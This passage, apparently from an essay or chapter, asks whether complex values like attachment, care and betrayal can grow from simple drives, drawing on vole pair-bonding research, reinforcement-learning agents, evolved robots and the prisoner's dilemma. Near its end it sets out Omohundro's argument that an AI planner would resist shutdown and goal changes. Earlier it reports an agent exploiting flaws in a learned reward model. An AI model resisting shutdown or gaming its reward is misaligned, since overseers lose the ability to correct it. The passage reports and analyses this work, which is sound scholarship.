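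The evidence about separation was also open to dispute. Robertson watched children, mostly in their second and third years, before, during and after stays in hospitals and residential nurseries. They went through protest, then despair, then a detachment in which some rejected their mothers on returning home. Bowlby admits that critics blamed almost anything but the mother's absence. The children had also lost their homes and routines, and no one person had taken the mother's place. In 1966 Christoph Heinicke and Ilse Westheimer compared separated children with a matched group who stayed at home, and Bowlby says their results broadly confirmed Robertson's. The comparison makes it unlikely that the children were just going through a difficult age, but it can't fully separate the effect of the mother's absence from the effects of the other changes.

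The most widely shared objection to Bowlby's theory concerns the long-term effects of attachment. According to *History of attachment theory*, the psychiatrist Michael Rutter challenged Bowlby's claims about the lasting harm of "maternal deprivation", and research that takes a family's social circumstances into account finds that these affect a child's long-term development more than the kind of attachment does. If that is right, Bowlby overstated the consequences of attachment. But he could still be right about how the bond forms, which is the part of his theory that bears on whether simple drives can produce complex values.

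### Pair bonds in prairie voles

Biologists have studied how the brain forms an attachment to one individual more directly in the prairie vole, a small rodent from central North America, than they can in children. In *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, Berendzen and Manoli (2022) estimate that roughly 4 to 9% of mammal species are socially monogamous, meaning that they form long-term pairs. Prairie voles are among them, although they sometimes mate outside the pair.

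The first signs of attachment in prairie voles came from live traps set in the field. Biologists caught males and females together more often than chance would predict, and often caught the same pair again. Traps for meadow voles, a close relative, held single animals.

Researchers test for a bond with the partner preference test. A vole first lives with a member of the opposite sex, often for some days. Researchers then tether the partner at one end of an enclosure and an unfamiliar vole at the other, and leave the first vole free to move between them. Over about three hours, they measure how long it huddles with each and how often it attacks. A bonded vole spends most of its time with its partner and often lunges at the stranger. Voles that lose a partner also behave more anxiously and show physical signs of stress, so the bond meets both parts of the definition of attachment.

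Two hormones seemed to explain it. Oxytocin, which also triggers contractions in birth and the release of milk, appeared to matter most in females, and the closely related vasopressin in males. Nuccio, Grippo and Singh (2026), in *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, review the main experiments. When researchers infused oxytocin into the brains of females, the females came to prefer a male partner to a stranger, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this. In males, a drug that blocked one type of vasopressin receptor before mating prevented both the preference for the partner and the attacks on strangers. (A receptor is a molecule on a cell that responds to a particular chemical.)

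Other chemicals also affect bonding, including the brain's own opioids. In the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, dopamine helps a bond form when it acts on one family of receptors but prevents it when it acts on another. Corticosterone, a stress hormone, stops females from forming new bonds but doesn't affect existing ones. Learning to prefer a partner and maintaining that preference must therefore depend on at least partly different processes.

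Comparisons between species gave oxytocin a central role in explaining pair bonding. Montane voles mate with many partners and form no lasting pairs. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in reward circuits, while in montane voles the receptors are denser in areas that control innate sexual behaviour.

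This suggested an appealingly simple mechanism. Mating releases oxytocin, which in a prairie vole acts on reward circuits while the brain processes the smell of a particular partner. The reward then attaches to that smell, much as the value of a meal attached to a face. A vole with the receptors elsewhere would enjoy mating but have no special interest in whom it mated with. On this account, a large difference in social life would result from the location of one kind of receptor.

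### Voles without oxytocin receptors

If that were right, a prairie vole with no working oxytocin receptors should not bond. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) made such voles using CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place. They produced three separate lines, each with a different fault in the receptor gene, and tested brain tissue with a radioactive substance that sticks to the receptor. They found no binding in voles with two faulty copies of the gene.

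Each vole lived for seven days with a normal member of the opposite sex and then spent three hours in the partner preference test. The people scoring the videos did not know which voles were mutants.

| Line | Fault in the gene | Mutants tested | Normal voles tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxtr1 | One extra DNA letter | 8 males, 8 females | 8 males, 8 females |
| Oxtr4 | Two small deletions | 21 males, 21 females | 25 males, 19 females |
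| Oxtr5 | One large deletion | 27 males, 21 females | 27 males, 19 females |

The comparison of huddling times thus included 106 mutants and 106 normal voles. In all three lines, mutants of both sexes huddled longer with their partners than with strangers, much as the normal voles did. The mutants also generally attacked strangers more than partners. The exception was the males of the Oxtr1 line, whose attacks on partners and strangers did not differ significantly, but there were only eight of them, so this result is hard to interpret.

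Vole mothers without the oxytocin receptor raised fewer pups per litter to weaning, and the pups weighed less, probably because the mothers released less milk. Many pups still survived, whereas mice without the receptor release no milk and lose all their pups within a day of birth. The mutant voles spent as much time with their pups as normal parents did. Removing the receptor therefore impaired a known function of oxytocin but did not stop the voles from forming bonds.

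A week together is ample time for a normal vole to bond, so a mutant that took five days instead of one could also have passed the test. The result shows that voles can bond without the receptor, but the receptor may still affect how quickly or easily they do so.

### Why drugs and gene deletion can disagree

In decades of drug studies, blocking oxytocin prevented bonding. Voles in the deletion study still bonded without the oxytocin receptor, but these results can both be correct.

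The drugs may have been less precise than researchers believed. A drug meant to block the oxytocin receptor could also block other receptors, and the bond might depend on one of those. Berendzen and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but it can't easily explain all the evidence. Berendzen and Manoli report that using viruses to lower the number of oxytocin receptors in particular parts of the adult brain has effects similar to those of the drugs.

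Another possible explanation is timing. The drugs and viruses interfere with a brain that developed with oxytocin receptors, while the mutants never had any. A brain that develops without the receptors might adjust to their absence, which biologists call compensation. Berendzen and Manoli describe a clear case in zebrafish. When researchers reduced the activity of a gene, the fish had severe defects in their blood vessels, but fish that lacked the gene altogether looked normal because other genes had become more active and made up for its loss.

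Nobody has yet found the equivalent in the voles. Berendzen and colleagues saw no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin in the mutants, and no change in a vasopressin receptor in the few animals they checked. They could have missed subtler changes.

A related idea is redundancy, in which two pathways can do the same job. Oxytocin can also act on a vasopressin receptor, so a vole without oxytocin receptors can still respond to it. But redundancy alone doesn't explain why drugs that block oxytocin receptors in adults prevent bonding. Either the drugs block both pathways, or the second pathway takes over only when the first has been missing since early development.

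Berendzen and Manoli suggest that evolution may have made pair bonding robust, so that voles tend to develop it even when a gene fails. They call this canalization, which is what biologists call development that reaches the same result from different starting points. Such robustness would make sense in an animal that depends on pairs to raise its young. But the main evidence for it is that voles still bond when a gene fails, so for now the term mostly describes this result rather than explaining it.

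Later reviews differ in how far they take the finding into account. Nuccio and colleagues say that it calls into question whether oxytocin is necessary for pair bonding, and they present it alongside the older drug studies without choosing between them. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* still says that partner preference relies on oxytocin signalling. That may be true of ordinary voles, but it doesn't follow that they could never have developed the preference without it.

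Researchers could test for compensation by removing the receptor from chosen brain regions in adult voles. To test for redundancy, they could breed voles without the vasopressin receptor, or without both receptors. The tools are improving, and *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain* describes a way to turn genes up or down in adult vole neurons without cutting the DNA.

Pair bonding in voles probably does not depend on a single molecule, as Marks (2023) reports in *Fresh questions about oxytocin as the 'love hormone' behind pair bonding*. The evidence from babies, monkeys and voles still supports a combination of drives and learning. Each animal needs drives specific enough to bring it to the right sort of creature, such as a pull towards soft contact, a moving parent or a mate. Harlow's monkeys show that a general reward like food is not enough. The animal also needs a way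 to learn which individual that creature is. No single receptor has so far proved indispensable, but Berendzen and colleagues removed only the oxytocin receptor, and the vasopressin receptor may yet prove necessary.

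## Learning agents given simple drives

Researchers can replace a simulated creature's drives and see what it comes to value, which they cannot do with a baby. They can also inspect every number inside the creature afterwards. Usually they write the drives by hand. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers on learning agents with some form of emotion. The designers had tied these emotions to quantities such as expected reward, so the agents did not learn them.

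In animals, the drives came from natural selection. Some researchers have therefore set up a search for the drive instead of writing it themselves.

### Searching for a reward

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether creatures could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. They filled an artificial world with simulated organisms, only some of which could learn. Populations that both evolved and learned were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one.

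An animal reproduces too late to learn anything from it, but *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution may be able to turn the information an animal constantly receives from its senses into rewards.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, note that Ackley and Littman evolved secondary rewards, the kind an animal normally has to learn. It is as if the baby in the earlier example were born with a value of 0.875 for something that predicts food. Singh and colleagues searched for the primary reward, which corresponds to an innate drive, and they defined the best one as follows:

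best reward = the reward *r* that gives the highest average *F*(*h*)

Here *h* is the history of one agent's life as it learns from *r*, and *F* is fitness, a score the researchers choose to stand in for reproductive success. The average is over many lives in different environments. The definition does not require the reward to resemble the fitness score.

Their example is a six-by-six grid with barriers. Throughout each life, one corner has food and another has water, but the corners change from one life to the next. Each meal satisfies the agent for one time step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

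Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving one number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one produced the fittest agents:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Under the best reward function, drinking raises a hungry agent's reward from −0.05 to −0.01. This gives the agent a small drive to drink, worth 0.04, even though drinking does not itself add to fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Some reward functions made agents value water so much that they were thirsty far less of the time but ate too seldom.

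A reward for eating alone doesn't work best because the agent lives for only 75,000 steps. With unlimited time it might, since the learning algorithm eventually finds the best behaviour for whatever reward it receives, and an agent rewarded only for food would eventually learn to drink first. But the value of food must spread backwards from the food corner, one step of the journey at a time, until it reaches the water. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately.

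The worst fitness-based reward scheme gave a positive reward for eating and 0 for everything else. Singh and colleagues suspect that it failed because it had no penalties. Their agents started with value estimates near zero for every action, so a small penalty would have made the actions an agent had tried look worse than those it hadn't, leading it to explore.

In another experiment, the food was inside two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger slightly less beside a half-open box than elsewhere. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which an observer might call play, so they had practice opening boxes by the time the food arrived.

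In both experiments the reward reflected what was true in every life, such as the need for water, and the agent learned the particulars of its own life, such as which corner the water was in. Bowlby drew a similar distinction between a baby's innate responses and its experience of one mother. The agent isn't attached to its corner, though, because if someone moved the water, it would presumably learn the new route and stop seeking out the old corner. The researchers had also greatly narrowed the search beforehand by letting the reward depend only on hunger and thirst, or on hunger and the state of the boxes. With thirst already included as a possible factor, the search only had to determine how much it mattered.

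### An infant with nothing but curiosity

A curiosity reward depends on what the agent already knows, whereas a reward for water depends on what is in the agent's world. The same ball can therefore be rewarding at first and dull later. Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, gave a simulated infant only a curiosity reward and put it in a room with a caregiver.

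The room was closed and held a pink ball and a green ball. The infant could turn, move forwards and back, and swing two jointed arms, and it could see 120 degrees in front of it. The caregiver followed a fixed script. It stood and watched until the infant "pointed", which meant facing something with an arm straight out for five time steps. Pointing at the caregiver started hide and seek, pointing at the pink ball made the caregiver roll it to the infant, and pointing at the green ball made the caregiver throw it around the room and chase it. If the infant never pointed, the caregiver watched for the whole 200-second episode.

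The infant had a world model, a network that learned to predict what the infant would observe next. Doyle and colleagues compared infants driven by five kinds of curiosity, most of them based on this model, with an infant that acted at random. The figures are averages over all of training.

| What earned reward | Episodes in which any game began | Episodes in which hide and seek began |
|---|---|---|
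| Novelty: observations unlike earlier ones | 91% | 15% |
| Uncertainty: outcomes on which ten predictors disagreed | 87% | 38% |
| Surprise: outcomes that the world model predicted badly | 73% | 7% |
| Progress compared with a recent world model | 42% | 23% |
| Progress compared with an average of older models | 14% | 7% |
| Nothing (random actions) | 39% | 30% |

The infants rewarded for novelty or uncertainty also explored more of the room and learned world models that predicted other infants' experiences well. The infant rewarded for surprise got the caregiver to roll it the ball, then spent most of its time knocking the ball back and forth between its own arms, because its model never became good at predicting the bounces. Researchers call this the white-noise problem, because random static would hold such an agent's attention in the same way.

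Using the uncertainty reward, Doyle and colleagues then varied how often the caregiver answered the infant's pointing, from 1% of episodes to 99%. Infants with attentive caregivers became much better at predicting the balls and the caregiver in lively scenes, and only slightly worse at predicting them in quiet ones.

Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can arise without a social reward or a special social module. They are right about the reward, since none of the five formulas includes the caregiver. But the designers wrote three games into the caregiver's script, made the caregiver the liveliest thing in the room, and decided what counted as pointing. An infant moving at random set off a game in 39% of episodes. The novelty-seeking infant started hide and seek half as often as the random one, and most of that infant's games began when it pointed at a ball.

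There is also little sign of attachment here. Only one caregiver was in the room, so the infant couldn't show a preference for one individual over another. Curiosity may even work against such a preference, because it fades as its object becomes predictable. The young monkeys' preference for Harlow's cloth mother, by contrast, grew with time and experience. I expect the novelty-seeking infant would choose a stranger with new games over a familiar caregiver.

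### What happens when praise stops

Parents also reward children directly, with smiles and praise, and many children keep behaving as they were taught when no parent is watching. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) shows why this is puzzling for a learner driven by reward.

The agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing three obstacles and a green square. Each step forwards carried a penalty of 0.045, and turning on the spot carried none. A caregiver, which existed only as a source of reward, gave the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached the green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver's rewards stopped, and an ordinary agent's performance quickly fell to zero.

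The fall follows from the agent's rewards. If the square is four steps ahead, a trip with the caregiver present yields a net reward of 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. After the caregiver leaves, the same trip yields −4 × 0.045 = −0.18, and the agent has correctly learned that it does better by staying where it is.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for any action in any position. While the caregiver was present, the agent learned from the real reward and stored examples to train this network. After the caregiver left, the agent learned from the network's predictions instead. It kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

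The internal reward could also teach the agent something new. In a further test, the agent trained with one obstacle and then faced five without the caregiver. An agent that kept learning from its internal reward did better than one that stopped learning when the caregiver left, and about as well as one that still received the real reward.

In another task, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached its goal. A boulder blocked the second player's way, and only the agent could pick it up and move it. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver left, and the ordinary agent stopped helping. The agent with the internal reward kept clearing the way on grids it had not seen before.

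The method fails if the caregiver leaves too early. With one-twelfth of the training data, the network predicted the caregiver's reward badly, and the agent exploited the errors by going round in loops that the network wrongly scored as good. Its internal reward went up while it reached the goal less often. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also foresee a problem with natural-looking praise. A caregiver might reward the agent as soon as it moves the boulder, because the agent's part is then done, but an agent trained this way would learn that moving boulders is the goal.

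This is the closest any of these agents comes to having a value in the sense used here, because the tendency is learned, outlasts the reward that created it, and applies on unfamiliar grids. But the designers made sure it would last by training the network on rewards given while the caregiver was present, then switching the agent over to that network when the caregiver left. If the network had kept training on the zero rewards that followed, it would presumably have learned that nothing earns praise. People do seem to keep some values after the praise ends. The experiment shows one way this could happen, but it isn't evidence that it happens this way in people.

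The agent isn't attached to its caregiver. The caregiver has no location on the grid, so the agent couldn't search for it, and its departure changes only where the reward comes from. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner liken their network to the internal working model of attachment theory, but the network predicts only what the caregiver will reward, whereas Bowlby's model is about how the caregiver will behave. Their network is more like the one trained to predict raters' preferences when engineers fine-tune a language model, a comparison they also make.

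### Sharing another agent's hunger

The boulder-moving agent helps because a third party once rewarded it for helping. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tried to get agents that only regulate their own bodies to help without a caregiver to reward them.

Each agent has an energy level, and its drive *D* measures how far that level is from its ideal. The agent earns reward whenever *D* falls. In the simplest environment, one agent, the possessor, has all the food. At each step it either eats or passes food to a partner that can do nothing for itself. Energy is either high or low, and high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step unless the agent eats. *D* is about 0.05 when energy is high and about 3.00 when it is low.

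Yoshida and Man compared a possessor that knew nothing of its partner's energy with one that could observe it. They also built a possessor whose own drive included the partner's:

*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. We can calculate the average drive one step after each action.

- **Uncoupled possessor.** Eating leaves it at 0.05. Passing brings a one-in-ten risk of low energy, so the average is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 ≈ 0.35. It eats.
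- **Coupled possessor.** Eating gives 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55, because the partner stays hungry. Passing gives about 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.37. It passes the food.

If both agents are low on energy, the coupled agent holding the food does better to feed itself first, because its partner's hunger counts only half as much as its own.

After training, uncoupled possessors rarely passed food, whether or not they could observe the partner's energy. Coupled possessors kept both agents fed. Those that couldn't observe the partner's energy passed food regardless of its level, while those that could passed it mainly when the level was low.

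The same pattern appeared when the possessor had to carry food from one end of a corridor to the other. It appeared again in an open field where both agents could move and an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it. There, even a selfish agent had some reason to keep its partner alive, but the uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help.

Real animals can't read one another's energy levels, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression. In the corridor, coupled agents that did this kept the pair alive for roughly 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 for agents that could read the expression but weren't coupled. The method depends on both agents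 having the same expression when they are in the same state, which the designers arranged.

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) rebuilt the experiment with a small hand-written controller that plans but doesn't learn. In a one-step version, the agent switched from eating to passing when the weight on its partner's distress reached about 0.91. By helping, the agent finished with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, while its partner rose from 0.19 to 0.44. The agent no longer helped when Sanyal cut the coupling or fed the wrong energy reading into it. In a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough to produce help when living and moving used little energy, but when they used more, no weight that Sanyal tried was enough.

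An obvious objection is that the designers simply told the agent to care. Yoshida and Man's formula directly rewards the agent when its partner's hunger falls, at half the rate for a fall in its own hunger. Sanyal replies that the controller has no separate term for the partner's welfare, because the partner's distress changes the agent's own bodily state and the agent then looks after itself as usual. This is a real difference in mechanism, but a designer still decided that another's hunger would count, and by how much.

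*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) supports the objection with a different kind of agent. Its agents also cooperated mainly because of the weight placed on the other's welfare, not because they learned about the other, and the paper predicts the same for any design that keeps that weight separate from the learning. Yoshida and Man's agents did learn how to help, including fetching the food, carrying it and, in some versions, noticing when the partner needed it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) cites their result as support for the emergence of "care". I think Sanyal's more cautious reading is better, that the agent helps but this isn't evidence of empathy.

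It isn't evidence of attachment either, because each agent had only one possible partner. Researchers could easily adapt the partner preference test for voles by letting the possessor choose between its training partner and a stranger, both hungry. With a weight of 0.5 on each, the possessor would have no reason to favour its training partner and would probably feed whichever was nearer.

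## Betrayal in evolved robots and repeated games

In the shared-hunger experiments, agents helped because their designers made a partner's hunger count as partly their own. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated robots that competed for food and did not share each other's hunger. They gave each robot a light that the others could see, then bred the best feeders for 500 generations to see how their use of the light would evolve.

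### How the lights went out near food

Ten robots shared a square arena, three metres across, that held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. A robot gained a point for every time step it spent near the food and lost one for every step near the poison. It could also switch on a ring of blue lights at any time without losing points.

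Each robot's controller connected eleven inputs, including the red and blue light in view, to three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the robot's blue light. Each of the robot's 33 genes set the strength of one connection. The controller was not much more complex than that of a Braitenberg vehicle with a lamp, and the robot did not learn during its life.

There were 100 groups of 10 robots. After each generation, the researchers picked the 200 highest scorers of the 1,000, mixed and mutated their genes, and randomly assigned the offspring to new groups. They ran the whole experiment 20 times, starting from random genes each time.

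The use of the light changed in steps:

1. The first robots lit up about half the time, wherever they were.
2. Robots soon evolved to find the food and stay there, which brought their lights there too. If eight of the ten robots are feeding and each is lit half the time, about four lights shine at the food and one elsewhere.
3. Blue light now gave away the food, although no robot had evolved to announce it. Robots that drove towards blue light found food sooner and so had more offspring.
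4. Only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away. A robot that lit up while feeding drew rivals to its own meal.
5. Robots that stayed dark near the food therefore scored better, and their genes spread.

To measure how much the light gave away, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked the quarters by how much blue light they contained, and recorded the proportion of time *p* that the food lay in each rank. Their index of information was:

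information = 1 − *H* / log 4, where *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The index is 0 if the food appears equally often in all four quarters and 1 if it is always in the brightest one. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. The index would be 0.12 if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. It then fell steeply until generation 46, and after generation 52 the robots were much less likely to light up near food than near poison.

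The robots never completely stopped lighting up near food, because the penalty for doing so depends on how strongly other robots follow blue light. As feeding robots lit up less, blue light became a less reliable sign of food and other robots became less drawn to it, so a robot lost less by lighting up. Selection against the light weakened until it only just offset the mutations that switched lights back on. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time.

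To test the role of mutation, Mitri and colleagues cut the rates of mutation and gene mixing a hundredfold halfway through the experiment. Robots then lit up near food 8% of the time instead of 12%. The light was still about as good a guide to food, because the robots were also better at finding food and more of them gathered there.

The researchers awarded no points for hiding anything. A connection that turns the lamp off when the floor sensor detects food would be enough to make the robots of generation 500 look as if they were keeping the food secret. A robot needs no idea of a rival or a secret to behave this way, so the motive is only apparent. The complexity came largely from the other robots, since a robot alone in the arena would have lost nothing by keeping its lamp on all day.

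This is much harder to settle in animals. Scrub jays move their hidden food if another bird watched them hide it. In *After 150 years of watching*, Abdai and Miklósi (2022) describe a dispute over whether the jays take the other bird's point of view or have simply learned to move food after being watched.

### Honest signals among relatives

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) had already used almost the same arena and robots, with 30 genes instead of 33, to find out when signals would be honest. They varied whether the robots in a group were clones or unrelated, and whether the next generation descended from the best individual robots or from all the robots in the best groups.

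| Parents of the next generation | Groups of clones | Groups of unrelated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Robots from the best groups | Honest signals | Honest signals |
| The best individual robots | Honest signals | Misleading signals |

Honest signalling evolved in two forms. Among clones from the best groups, robots in 12 of the 20 runs lit up near the food and drove towards blue light. In the other eight runs they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling at the food worked better, but none of the eight populations that signalled at the poison switched to it during the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would no longer have matched the others.

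Relatedness matters because a robot that signals at the food gives up part of its own meal to help others find theirs. The biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours such a sacrifice, and Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, give his condition as:

relatedness × benefit to the other − cost to oneself > 0

Suppose a robot loses 2 points by signalling and another robot gains 5. Multiplying the gain by the robots' relatedness and subtracting the loss shows whether signalling spreads. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so the result is 1 × 5 − 2 = 3 and signalling spreads. For unrelated robots it is 0 × 5 − 2 = −2 and signalling dies out. Waibel and colleagues bred simulated foraging robots and found that their altruism depended on relatedness and on how much the altruist lost and the recipient gained. Choosing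 whole groups as parents can have a similar effect, because a robot then gains from its group's success even if another robot earned the points.

Signals change gradually from honest to unreliable as relatedness falls. Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, bred groups of robots at five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1 and found that blue light indicated the location of food more reliably when the robots were more closely related. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports a similar result in bacteria evolved in the laboratory, whose chemical signalling partly broke down as relatedness fell.

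When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they tended to light up far from the food, but in 17 of the 20 runs they were still drawn to blue light. Floreano and colleagues called this deceptive. According to Mitri, being able to light up lowered these groups' scores by 4.7% but raised scores by 7.1% to 16.7% in the other three conditions.

"Deceptive" may be too strong a word for the signals. Mitri traced the lower scores to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light, which scored almost nothing on average. The other 97.7% did about as well as the best. In retelling the 2007 experiment, Mitri dropped the word "deceptive" and wrote only that the signals reduced the groups' performance.

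Betrayal requires a victim who relies on the betrayer's cooperation, so neither going dark nor shining in the wrong place is betrayal yet. A robot that goes dark at the food withholds help it never offered. Robots that follow blue light rely on a pattern in the arena rather than on another robot's cooperation. They can't tell one robot from another, and they keep no record of who lit up where. Betrayal needs a partner with some reason to expect help, such as having received it before.

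### When defection pays

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of such a partnership. In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A player's points depend on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting always earns more: 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Another round changes the calculation, because the other player can respond to a defection by defecting.

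Around 1980 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the game against one another. A very short program called tit-for-tat did best. It cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move.

Axelrod also worked out when a player facing tit-for-tat can't do better than to keep cooperating. Let *w* be the chance that another round follows the current one. Tit-for-tat depends only on the other player's last move, so we need to check only two kinds of defection.

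A player can defect once against tit-for-tat, then cooperate in the next round to restore mutual cooperation. The defection earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round tit-for-tat defects in return, so the player gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. That round happens only with probability *w*, so the expected change is 2 − 3*w*, which is positive if *w* is below 2/3.

A player who **defects from now on** again gains 2 at first, but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. The expected number of later rounds is *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w*/(1 − *w*). The expected change is therefore 2 − 2*w*/(1 − *w*), which is positive if *w* is below 1/2.

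Tit-for-tat has to withstand both, so the chance of another round must be at least 2/3.

| Chance of another round | Expected change from one defection | Expected change from defecting from now on |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.7 | −16 |
| 75% | −0.25 | −4 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −1 |
| 25% | +1.25 | +1.33 |

When the chance of another round is 60%, permanent defection is a mistake, but a player can profit by alternating between defection and cooperation. The 2/3 threshold depends on these payoffs. If mutual cooperation earned 4 instead of 3, a player who defected once would gain 1 and then lose 4 in the next round, so tit-for-tat would be stable whenever the chance of another round was at least 1/4.

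A player who defects after a run of mutual cooperation has betrayed the other player in the full sense used here. Yet the same player, with the same interest in points, would be loyal when the chance of another round is 90% and disloyal when it is 25%. Only the likely length of the game has changed, though someone watching both games might attribute the difference to character.

The condition does not explain how cooperation begins. A population of constant defectors is also stable, because a lone newcomer playing tit-for-tat scores 0 in its first round against each of them and 1 in every later round, while the defectors score 1 against each other in every round.

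### Gratitude, guilt and indignation

People usually return favours without working out the chance of another round. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, the biologist Robert Trivers (1971) proposed that natural selection had given them feelings that regulate the exchange of help, including friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust, suspicion, some aspects of guilt and what he called moralistic aggression (indignation at cheats). He also counted some forms of dishonesty and hypocrisy among these adaptations, because he thought that everyone has tendencies both to help and to cheat.

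The feelings correspond fairly well to the moves of tit-for-tat. Gratitude leads a person to repay help, and indignation leads them to withhold it from someone who cheated. Guilt may lead a cheat to make amends before a single defection turns into a long feud. If Trivers was right, a person could be born ready to feel these things and learn from experience whom to feel them towards, much as an infant learns whom to cling to.

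Some animals return help selectively. In an experiment that Stevens and Duque (2016) describe, pairs of flycatchers could attack an owl near neighbours who had helped them before or one near neighbours who had not. Thirty of the 32 pairs went to the neighbours who had helped, and the other two stayed at their own nests. The birds evidently kept track of who had helped, but the result doesn't show whether they felt anything like gratitude.

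Such cases seem to be uncommon. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, say that researchers have demonstrated relatively few outside our own species, and that most animal cooperation rests on kinship or common interests. To find out why, they simulated pairs of robots that foraged together. From time to time one robot got stuck. Its partner could free it five times faster by coming close and waiting there, but lost some feeding time by doing so. Each robot had an input that recorded how often its partner had helped it, so it had all the information tit-for-tat requires.

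In ten runs of 2,000 generations, unrelated robots evolved to feed efficiently and hardly ever helped. The record of past help did not affect their behavior.

These robots were capable of reciprocity and could benefit from it, but it never arose unaided. André and Nolfi bred a reciprocating robot by awarding extra points for helping when the record was good and deducting points for helping when it was bad. When they added about one such robot per generation to ordinary populations, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs.

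Reciprocity was hard to evolve because at least 15 mutations separated a purely selfish robot from an efficient reciprocator, and the robots partway there did badly. Some were so attracted to their partner that they neglected to feed, and others ran into their partner and couldn't get away. Reciprocity is beneficial only if enough others already reciprocate, so selection did not preserve these clumsy first attempts and improve them. Many game theory models leave out this difficulty because a single mutation in them turns a defector into a finished tit-for-tat player.

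Starting with robots that always freed their partners did not help either. Unrelated robots descended from these helpers stopped freeing their partners before they became selective about whom to help.

This weakens Trivers's proposal more as an account of how the feelings first arose than as an account of what they do now. André and Nolfi accept that reciprocity has evolved in some species, and suggest that it may start where animals already gain something by helping. Their result also counts against a simple answer to whether complex motives grow out of simple ones, because the complex tendency did not appear even though the robots had a simple score, plenty of time and a clear advantage to gain from reciprocity.

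Indignation may also have a different origin from the one Trivers proposed. People sometimes punish a cheat even when they are likely to lose more than they gain, which is hard to explain as protecting their own future exchanges. *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (2000) describes a model in which a readiness to punish can spread even though it benefits the group but leaves the punisher worse off. In that model, too, people who do not reciprocate can remain a considerable part of the population, 20% in one simulation.

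### Betrayal as a means to something else

Selection can favour a tendency to cheat, and an animal can learn from experience that cheating benefits it. A system that plans ahead could also choose betrayal after calculating that it would help, without any inherited or learned tendency to cheat.

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued more generally in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable planner reason to protect itself, acquire resources and keep others from changing its goal. His example was a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers took special care, it would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, but the planner works them out as means to its goal, so they are not innate drives in the sense used here.

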